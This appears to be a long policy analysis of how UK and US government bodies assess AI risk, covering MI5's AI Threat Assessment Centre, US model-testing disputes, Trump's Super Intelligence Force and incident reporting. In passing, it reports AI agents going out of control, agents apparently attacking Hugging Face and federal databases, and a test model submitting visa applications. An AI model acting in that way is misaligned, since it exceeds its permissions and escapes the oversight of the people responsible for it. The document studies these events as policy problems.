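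The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, influenza, and had planned more for coping with the effects of a disease than for stopping its spread. They had also paid too little attention to how risks might combine, to long-term risks and to especially vulnerable people. The report recommended that the government assess a range of scenarios for each risk. For emergencies that affect the whole of society, it recommended abolishing the lead-department model and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparation.

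The government replied in January 2025, agreeing that the Cabinet Office should take a stronger lead on emergencies of this size and promising a national pandemic exercise for that autumn. It kept the lead-department model, arguing that departments have the expertise and working relationships to manage the risks in their own fields. That is a reasonable defence of having departments write the plans, but it doesn't really answer the Inquiry's complaint about the parts of an emergency that no plan covers.

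Two of the Inquiry's findings apply quite directly to AI, although AI differs from a virus in many ways and most uses of it won't cause a national emergency. The first concerns reliance on one scenario. The NCSC's 2024 forecast assumed no major breakthrough and had no alternative version in case one happened. A forecast with two or three versions, such as slow, steady and fast progress in AI, would have given ministries another version to use when Mythos appeared.

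The other is the neglect of combined risks. Suppose that nine sectors each have a 3% chance of suffering a severe cyber attack within two years. If the attacks are independent, the chance that three or more sectors suffer one is only about 0.2%. But suppose that a single new AI model would make all nine attacks possible, so that they happen together or not at all. The chance of three or more is then 3%, fifteen times as high, although no department's estimate has changed. Reality would lie somewhere in between. Each lead department could estimate its own 3% correctly and still have no reason to notice the difference, so the Cabinet Office would have to ask all nine about the same AI model at the same time.

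## The United Kingdom's AI Threat Assessment Centre

The UK now has a body that could give every lead department the same starting assumption about AI. On 13 October 2026 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) in his annual public speech on threats to the country. It is a joint assessment centre, which combines staff and information from several agencies to produce one agreed assessment.

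### What McCallum announced

The centre is part of MI5 and works from its London headquarters. MI5 launched it earlier in the year, according to CNA. Constantin (2026) reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that it draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. Its assessments are "all-source", meaning that they use secret and public information of every kind, and McCallum wants them to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre will also help to rank AI threats. The government will still decide what to do about them, El Balad reported.

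McCallum wanted the centre mainly to give the government "a single version of the truth", because different departments might otherwise give ministers competing views. This is a real problem, since AISI's test results, the NCSC's forecasts and the Cabinet Office's risk scores rest on different evidence. They don't necessarily contradict one another, but a minister would have to work out how they fit together.

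He was also worried about speed, since MI5's teams that look five years ahead see that period shrinking. He said he was now responsible for making MI5 change faster than people usually like. A joint centre doesn't obviously help with this, because several agencies take longer to agree on a text than one does. If they needed three months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by about half in that time, based on the doubling time of just under five months that AISI estimated in February. The centre will probably have to issue short, frequent updates to be of much use.

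### How a joint assessment centre works

MI5 already had two such centres. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre opened in 2003, and the Joint State Threats Assessment Team, which covers hostile governments, came later.

Agencies lend, or second, staff to a joint centre but remain their employers. A seconded police analyst knows how to read police files and can usually still consult them. She can compare an arrest report with a message that GCHQ intercepted, without either organisation sending its raw files to everyone else. The analysts then agree on a judgement and report it without revealing the source. Only a small group sees the underlying material, which meets much of the objection that a full merger would expose secret sources.

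The best-known product of this method is the national terrorism threat level, which has five grades. The UK raised it to the second highest, "severe", in April 2026. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), a page on a police website, defines "severe" as meaning that an attack is highly likely. According to NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*, the grade refers to the next six months. If the terrorism centre uses the British analysts' common scale, "severe" means an 80–90% chance of an attack in that period. ProtectUK does not mention the six months, and its definition of the top grade, "critical", differs only in adding that the attack is highly likely "in the near future".

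The terrorism centre sets this level independently of ministers, who might prefer a lower one before a big public event or a higher one when they ask Parliament for new powers. Ministers decide on the response, such as whether to put soldiers outside public buildings. McCallum described the same division between assessment and response for AITAC, but MI5 has apparently not said publicly whether ministers could influence the AI centre's judgements.

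A single threat level doesn't suit AI, because AI can contribute to fraud, propaganda, cyber attacks and weapons, whereas a terrorist attack is one kind of event. One grade would combine cyber attacks, where McCallum says AI is already "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders, with biological weapons, where he says the danger has not yet materialised. AITAC will need to judge each misuse separately, over its own time period.

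The terrorism centre gets most of its evidence from intelligence agencies, which can also lend it staff. Much of the best evidence about AI belongs instead to the companies that build the models, and they share it voluntarily.

### Biological weapons as a test

McCallum gave more weight to biological weapons than to any other misuse of AI. In the question session, reported in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said AI might give dangerous knowledge to people with little skill if the models' safeguards fail. He said it might also generate new pathogens.

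MI5 holds much of the evidence about intent. McCallum said that many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for the past 25 years but have found them hard to get. MI5 has also caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. McCallum did not say that these were the same people who wanted the weapons.

AI developers supply some of the evidence about capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies have mixed motives, because warnings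 advertise how powerful their products are but stricter safeguards annoy paying customers.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave a set of laboratory tasks to 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

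The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so AI might even have doubled the success rate. The trial used models from mid-2025, the same generation that had made Anthropic and OpenAI cautious. It is decent evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about the more capable models released since.

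The trial also didn't test trained people, who may matter more. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian, as Constantin reported, that the more immediate concern is states and well-resourced groups, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She said that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers. On McCallum's first danger, which concerned people with little skill, the trial fits Lentzos's view better than his, but it can't show whether AI helps experts as much as she fears. That would require a similar trial with trained biologists.

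A joint centre has to combine all this into one estimate. Suppose a group must get past four barriers (knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and delivery) and has a 10% chance at each. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If AI removed the knowledge barrier, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. If twenty such groups tried within two years, removing that barrier would raise the chance that at least one succeeded from about 0.2% to about 2%. A 2% chance scores 3 out of 5 on the national risk register's scale.

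These numbers are invented, and real barriers are not independent, but they show how the danger could become ten times greater even though almost every group would still fail. MI5 is best placed to estimate how many groups might try, and AISI can estimate how much a model lowers the knowledge barrier. Neither could produce the 2% alone, which is a good argument for a joint centre.

The calculation also requires knowledge of disease, which the centre may lack. None of its three named contributors specialises in the subject, although AISI studies the use of AI for biological weapons. Assessing novel pathogens would require even more of this knowledge, because the centre would have to judge whether a design that looks dangerous on a computer would survive and spread. The list of contributors may be incomplete, so the centre may already have such experts.

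McCallum's concern about unskilled terrorists depended on safeguards failing. AISI can test the safeguards on a company's product, but some models can be downloaded by anyone, and users can often remove the safeguards from those. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), acknowledged that Britain cannot isolate itself because increasingly capable models are openly distributed. The centre therefore also has to estimate how soon a downloadable model will be able to do what only a protected one can do today.

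### Risks without an attacker

McCallum also talked about risks from AI itself, which he called "the alignment problem", the field's term for the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. He said humans have no experience of facing an actor that can out-think them. The Independent reported that MI5 had started work on these risks before the centre existed.

A threat centre is an unusual place to assess this risk. It normally assesses who intends harm and what they are able to do, and MI5's usual methods, such as informants and surveillance, don't work on a computer program. Analysts would instead have to assess how often a model behaves dangerously in tests and whether it behaves the same way outside them. AISI and the developers know most about this. Constantin reported that OpenAI told MPs on the day of McCallum's speech that more incidents of AI slipping out of control might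 come to light. MI5 is unlikely to know what has happened if the developer itself isn't sure.

There is still a case for including these risks. The victim of a network intrusion may not know at first whether the intruder is a foreign state, a criminal or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. A centre with staff from MI5, the National Crime Agency and AISI could consider all three possibilities at once. The drawback is secrecy. University researchers can find mistakes in the many results AISI publishes, but they couldn't do that with a classified assessment.

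AI can also cause harm without being aimed at a victim or escaping human control. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, thought that the centre made sense, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*. She pointed to an AI-generated newsreader created by Islamic State supporters after an attack on a Russian concert hall in 2024. But she also argued that McCallum had understated how social-media algorithms radicalise young people. The newsreader fits a threat centre's remit easily because somebody made it to spread propaganda, but an algorithm that recommends extremist videos to keep teenagers watching does not, even if it does more damage.

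None of the contributors McCallum named is a civil-protection body, although MI5 has made protecting critical infrastructure one of its main areas of work, alongside terrorism and hostile states, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. The lack of civil-protection staff isn't necessarily a flaw, because the centre assesses threats rather than whole risks. But it means the Cabinet Office has to incorporate the centre's judgements into the national risk register. AITAC could help by giving all departments common assumptions about attackers, as Estonia's Government Office could do for its ministries. It is not publicly known whether AITAC does this.

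### What one agreed view can hide

"A single version of the truth" appeals to a minister with ten minutes to read, but analysts who disagree can produce one by splitting the difference. If the NCSC's staff put the chance of an attack at 25% and AISI's staff put it at 70%, a compromise of "realistic possibility" (40–50%) would match neither group's view. It would also hide the most useful fact, that people with access to different evidence had reached very different conclusions. The minister would learn more from both figures and one sentence on why they differ.

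In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces agreed assessments for ministers. The Butler Review of 2004 concluded that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough. The committee's own assessments had contained stronger warnings about those limits. AITAC's judgements will also have to reach the public, and press reports have already changed the NCSC's probability terms within a day or so of publication.

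So far the centre has not stopped its contributors from publishing their own assessments. Three weeks after the speech, the NCSC published its assessment of AI and cyber intrusion to 2028 under its own name. AITAC had apparently published nothing by the end of November. This is less surprising given that MI5's terrorism centre also keeps nearly everything secret except the threat level. But it means that people outside government can't check the accuracy of AITAC's forecasts, although they can check the NCSC's.

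### What ministers did with the warnings

The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ briefed the Cabinet in October. McCallum told ministers that AI was the most important thing they should be thinking about, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing The Times. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments did too little despite warning signs. The comparison proves little, since people remember the warnings that came true. The briefing was part of a roughly yearly review, not a response to an imminent danger. Yearly reviews are infrequent for a technology that can change noticeably between two of AISI's tests.

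Ministers already had more concrete evidence of weaknesses in public bodies. Over the summer, the government's own cyber-security coordinators had found 407 flaws in nine of them. One was critical and would have let an attacker change the code of an important digital service.

The day before McCallum's speech, the government announced measures on AI risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) shows that the government was much firmer about some of them than others.

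| Measure | How far the government had committed itself |
|---|---|
| Use advanced AI to find flaws in more government systems | Going ahead, after two pilots helped to find and fix over 1,000 |
| Test the newest models at AISI | Already under way |
| Work out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents | Under way, with the NCSC and AISI |
| Protect hospitals and utilities better against AI that evades human oversight | To "explore", partly through a cyber-security bill |
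| Identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses | To consider |

The government was going ahead with the measures its own staff could carry out, while those that would put duties on others were still under discussion. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, made much the same complaint in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also warned that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, not to AI companies.

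Polo's last point matters a good deal for AITAC, because if a model escapes from a developer's test but never reaches a hospital or a waterworks, no operator has anything to report and only the developer knows. Near misses of this kind are the best early evidence about risks from AI itself. The government wants to work out the details with the operators and technical experts who would have to apply them, which is a fair reason to be slow. But until the government decides, AITAC will depend on what companies choose to tell it.

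Narayan's own speech supports her criticism. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until it created factory inspectors in 1833, starting with four. The government now has well over a hundred technical experts at AISI, but they need the developers' permission to carry out inspections.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him warning that AI systems might soon be able to build their successors without human control. He based this partly on talks with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the heads of AI companies. AISI had also briefed him in a four-page letter, which he had asked it to publish (AI Security Institute, 2026). Downing Street's announcement did not mention AITAC. AISI is the right body to ask about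 what models can do, and the centre may have advised him in secret. Still, seven weeks after McCallum promised a single version of the truth, AISI, one of the contributors to it, was briefing the prime minister in its own name.

Burnham also spoke about a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. Speed alone is weak evidence, because skilled attackers with ordinary automated tools can be fast too. To find out whether the attackers used AI, investigators would need the NCSC's knowledge of the intrusion, AISI's knowledge of what current models can do and MI5's knowledge of who might have been behind it.

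## The United States' intelligence chief, model testers and civil agencies

In Britain, the AI Threat Assessment Centre judges the danger and ministers decide how to respond. In October 2026 the United States gave a large part of both jobs to one official, Jay Clayton. As Director of National Intelligence, he already oversaw the country's intelligence agencies and their yearly threat assessment. President Trump also put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has to keep the country ahead in AI and report on AI's risks.

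Other agencies hold much of the evidence the intelligence chief needs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, also tests them. CISA, the cyber-security agency, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) both belong to the Department of Homeland Security.

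| Body | What it assesses | How far ahead | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Threats from hostile states and groups | The coming year | The president, Congress, the public |
| CAISI | What AI models can do and how secure they are | Current models and some unreleased ones | Companies, agencies and, until June 2026, the public |
| NSA | The cyber skills of the most advanced models | Models shortly before release | Officials with security clearance, some developers |
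| CISA | Weaknesses in civilian government systems and critical infrastructure | Mostly the present | Agencies and operators |
| FEMA | What disasters would do, mainly through the states' own assessments | About three years between assessments | State and local planners |

FEMA leaves much of the analysis to the states that receive its preparedness grants. They choose which threats and hazards to assess and estimate, for example, how many people would need shelter. A state could include an AI-assisted attack on its power supply, but it would have to find out for itself what attackers can do.

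### What the 2026 threat assessment says about AI

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released the latest Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that ODNI was meeting a legal duty and that the briefing conveyed the whole intelligence community's assessment (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). According to Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026), the assessment covers the coming year and has three parts, on the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors".

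The assessors call AI a defining technology of the twenty-first century, the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset (2026) reported. Like the Norwegian and Dutch services, they see it as strengthening familiar threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. They report that armies have used AI in recent wars to pick targets and speed up decisions, and warn that autonomous weapons need careful handling before anyone deploys them. They focus most on China because it is spreading AI quickly at home and abroad, helped by skilled people, large amounts of data and government money.

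In the 2024 edition, the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than governments and companies could prevent dangerous outcomes. They also wrote at some length about election interference, disinformation and authoritarian governments' use of technology. The 2025 edition discussed AI mostly under China, which the agencies thought almost certainly had a national strategy to overtake the United States in AI influence by 2030. AI is more prominent in the 2026 edition than in either, although it still has only one short chapter. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* describes the section on technological challenges as the first of its kind, and it is the first main section on the subject, though the 2024 edition had a shorter passage on disruptive technology.

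Disinformation has almost disappeared from the discussion of AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) also points out this omission. The agencies may have concluded that AI-made propaganda does less damage than they feared in 2024, or their leaders may have lost interest in the subject. The omission is poor evidence that the activity has stopped, because the Norwegian Intelligence Service had described large-scale Russian use of AI for propaganda only six weeks earlier.

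The timing was also unlucky. Within weeks of the assessment's release, Anthropic revealed its flaw-finding model Mythos, which changed the administration's AI policy. The next edition should come out around March 2027. Until then, the official public account of the coming year will be one that predates Mythos.

ODNI is also limited by its job of watching foreigners. The attacker in the Monterrey case used American products, and assessing what those products can do is up to the agencies that test models.

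### Who tested models under the 2024 memorandum

President Biden had settled that question in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, became the companies' official point of contact for testing. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*. The Department of Energy had to develop quick tests for nuclear and radiological dangers. The NSA was to build up classified testing of models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, in coordination with the institute.

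So Commerce dealt with the companies, and agencies with secret knowledge tested for the dangers they knew best. In November 2024 the institute set up a task force, TRAINS, to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA, ten of the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health among its first members. They planned to develop tests and assess risks jointly. The list included the Department of Homeland Security but did not name FEMA, which is part of that department.

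This arrangement initially survived the change of president. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the institute its present name in June 2025, and Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it seventeen tasks, including national-security evaluations, according to NIST. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

A month later, in the first week of June 2026, Trump signed two documents. The second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded and replaced NSM-25. It is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and spies faster. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary. Under it, the DNI must give priority to foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the DNI and the NSA must write standard methods for testing AI in national-security work.

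The other document, Executive Order 14409, created a process for testing what companies' models can do. The administration had spent much of the spring fighting over it.

### The "knife fight" over testing

On 5 May CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The tests would take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Within days the announcement was gone from the website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that officials had told CAISI's staff to remove it without telling them why.

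The Washington Post soon gave a reason. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One person called it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national-security aides. According to a summary of the Post's report in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), the White House had proposed an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce was resisting.

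The security side's best argument is that the NSA employs very good hackers, who can help judge whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous. The agency also knows of software flaws and attack methods that it can't share with a civilian office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency early access to the most capable hacking tools. The NSA was already testing Mythos by then, according to Defense One's sources. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that in earlier tests the companies had done a lot of "hand holding" and had themselves explained what a model would do, but that the government now felt ready to test the model alone.

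Secrecy is also useful because an adversary who knew exactly which attacks the government tests for could work out which ones the government might miss. Hickok (2026) accepts this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, even though she opposes the order.

Commerce had a head start because CAISI had been building expertise since 2024, as Lawfare pointed out, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from the same period. AI also affects much more than cyber security, and a spy agency has little reason to know about most of it. As a civilian body, CAISI could publish what it found. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's role, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. AI analysts said that the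 process in Trump's executive order could complicate release plans if companies feared that national-security officials might call a model risky and delay it.

Some of Trump's advisers cared more about how much testing there would be than about who did it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's former AI adviser, warned that an overzealous process would slow companies down no matter who ran it.

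Himes wanted both the NSA and Commerce involved, and he was probably right. Commerce's CAISI already had access to classified test environments and chaired a task force that included the NSA, so the two sides could have kept sharing the technical work. They couldn't as easily share the power to decide which models count as dangerous and whether to tell anyone.

### What the June order decided

Trump cancelled a first signing of the order in late May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" and feared it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. The draft gave the government 90 days to study a model. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, as Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported.

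Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role. The director of the NSA then decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and others. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence for new models.

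The NSA therefore gained the power to decide about cyber risk, though Commerce still has a say. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways a dangerous model could go undetected. Its developer might not submit it, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The service also asks how other government actions might affect companies' cooperation. The administration had recently made Anthropic suspend access to an advanced model. A company that expects the same treatment has a reason to withhold a new model from the testers, even if testing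 is voluntary.

Biological risk is a bigger gap. The order's benchmark measures only cyber skills, and NSPM-11 has no direct replacement for the 2024 provisions on testing companies' models for nuclear and radiological risks. Its classified annex might contain one, and CAISI and the Energy Department may have continued their tests. But although the public documents now name a decision-maker for models that can hack, they name none for models that could help someone make a pathogen, the misuse that worried the head of MI5 most.

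A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, though it could still test models internally. *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Republican Senator Budd's office published on his website, defended the centre and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, including its research on security weaknesses.

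Secrecy is hardest to justify for those comparisons. Anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models, so withholding the results hides little from foreign governments but deprives American hospitals and water companies of a free warning. A secret benchmark for unreleased American models is easier to justify. Even then, the NSA could publish the general result and withhold the test questions, which is roughly what Britain's AI Security Institute does. Hickok's other complaint is harder to answer. Trump's order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so nobody outside the process can check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently.

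### CISA's share of the work

Trump's June order gave CISA the most practical jobs. It had 30 days to issue directives to protect civilian government systems and to help states and operators get AI tools for defence. The order specifically mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CISA was also to help the Treasury form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. Such practical help could benefit a waterworks with a default password and no security staff more than model benchmarks would.

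The main difficulty is a shortage of money and staff. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's cuts to agencies undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI's risks. The Brennan Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but the cuts also pose a practical problem, because AI tools find flaws faster than before and people still have to check the findings and persuade thousands of small operators to install the fixes.

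### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the force on 4 October 2026, five days after executives of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. He prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told government agencies to use it too, so the force's name does not mean it deals only with machines smarter than people.

Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator who became DNI in August, chairs the force. He helped set up his law firm's cyber-security practice, according to Financial Express. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The members include Vice President JD Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries,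 with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Journal's account of the charter.

The charter calls for a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the period started then, which makes the report due around 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement would make it due about 1 February. The force can also continue beyond 120 days or hand its work to an existing agency.

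The force will look at finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. This is broad enough for a national risk assessment, which Britain's Cabinet Office spreads over many ministries and revises regularly. The force has four months and its leaders have full-time jobs elsewhere, so it will depend heavily on what other agencies already know.

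At its first meeting the force decided to commission a separate report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third subject is especially welcome, because neither the Annual Threat Assessment nor the NSA's benchmark is designed to find out whether a model stays under its developer's control. But Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, and he had already objected to the June order and warned against overzealous testing. If the council writes the report, his role is a reason to look for dissenting views in the text, though not to dismiss the scientists' work.

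Officials told the Journal that the force would rely mainly on industry to manage risk. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Two Democrats in Congress criticized the initiative. Lori Trahan said that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protection or just publicity.

### Who should hear about an incident first

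The review of incident reporting could have more lasting effects than the report itself. Under the charter, the force is to examine how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other failures. Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning.

The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stan reports. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The case shows that an incident can be a problem without anyone hacking anything. A form with boxes for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks might have no place for it.

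It is less clear what the force could do if a company stays silent. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report such events, but the force is also supposed to recommend improvements under agencies' existing powers. A general duty to report would probably need a new law. But Congress told CISA in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. A utility and the AI company whose model attacked it could therefore report the same event to different departments, or only one of them might report it. In July, for example, Hugging Face disclosed an attack before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

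A company's willingness to report will depend partly on who reads the reports. The Justice Department has created its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Ferguson's commission can also sue companies. A developer whose model did something alarming but harmless would have to consider whether an honest report might lead to a lawsuit.

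Since the 1970s, American pilots have reported near misses to NASA, the space agency, instead of to the regulator. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons, and the regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. A similar reporting system for AI could send urgent warnings to CISA and the NSA at once and keep routine near misses away from prosecutors. It would be harder to run than the aviation system, because there are so few leading AI companies that an expert could often guess which one a nameless report came from.

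### Does being first lower the risk?

Trump wants the force to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans, aims the administration considers compatible. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would make the country better able to deal with the dangers, particularly those from adversaries.

Mythos is good evidence for his view. An American company built it, told the government, and let selected organisations use it to look for flaws in their own systems before most people had access. If a hostile state had built the same model first, American companies might have first learned of it when they were attacked with it.

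But a lead is only useful in this way if somebody uses it for defence. The government cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30 after Trump voiced concern about competition with China. If officials treat every week of testing as a week lost to China, they will use up the advantage that made the lead valuable. A lead also doesn't protect against dangers that start in the leading companies' own laboratories. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), Trump announced the task force after AI agents had gone out of control and tried to hack into federal databases.

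The two sides disagree about whether going faster lowers the total risk, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of taking the lead, and that if it does there is a 10% chance of a disaster, which adds 3 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that accidents with America's own models add another 2, for a total of 5%. Going faster cuts the rival's chance to 20%, which lowers the risk from a rival's lead to 2 points. If the haste raises the accident risk to 2.5 points, the total falls to 4.5% and Clayton is right. If it raises the accident risk to 4 points, the total rises to 6% and he is wrong. Nobody knows the real numbers, but whether being first lowers risk depends on them, not on which goal someone prefers.

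Somebody in government has to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, and a president may reasonably want one team to do so. But a team responsible for America's lead in AI has a motive to find the accident risk small. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. The force regulates nothing, so its conflict is milder, but it will still shape what the president hears.

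Clayton's position makes the conflict more awkward, because ODNI also produces the Annual Threat Assessment. Analysts there will be finishing the 2027 edition at about the time he delivers the force's report. Professional standards are supposed to protect them from pressure, and Clayton may well leave them alone. He did tell senators at his confirmation hearing that AI was both an opportunity and a threat. The simplest safeguard would be to have others, such as the Energy Department's laboratories and CAISI, publish an estimate of the accident risk before the force recommends anything.

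### Assessments that look decades ahead

None of these reports covers much beyond the next year or the next model. The government used to have a small unit for longer-term analysis, the Strategic Futures Group, in ODNI's National Intelligence Council. Every four years it published *Global Trends*, a study of the next two decades or so. The last edition, from 2021, described five possible futures for 2040 and so avoided the mistake of planning around a single scenario.

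Gabbard closed the unit in August 2025 as part of a plan to shrink ODNI. Her office said that a draft of the next edition violated professional standards and served a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. A breach of professional standards would be a good reason to rewrite a draft, but it is worrying to reject one for conflicting with the president's priorities, because analysts who look twenty years ahead should sometimes reach conclusions that the current president dislikes. Outsiders can't judge either claim because the draft hasn't been published.

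ODNI has become smaller and less stable since then. In June 2026 Trump put Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, in charge, and further staff cuts followed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the cuts and had earlier proposed limiting the office to 650 full-time staff. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) argued in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that the office had become less rigorous and less politically neutral. Clayton replaced Pulte in August. A small office can still write a good yearly assessment, since the agencies do most of the analysis, but long-range work is easy to cut because nobody notices the loss for years.

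Civil-protection agencies also assess long-term risks, as Congress requires. A December 2022 law directs the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to assess global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could seriously set back human civilisation. They must include experts' estimates for the next 30 years and say whether the risk is likely to rise or fall in the next ten. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for them and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024.

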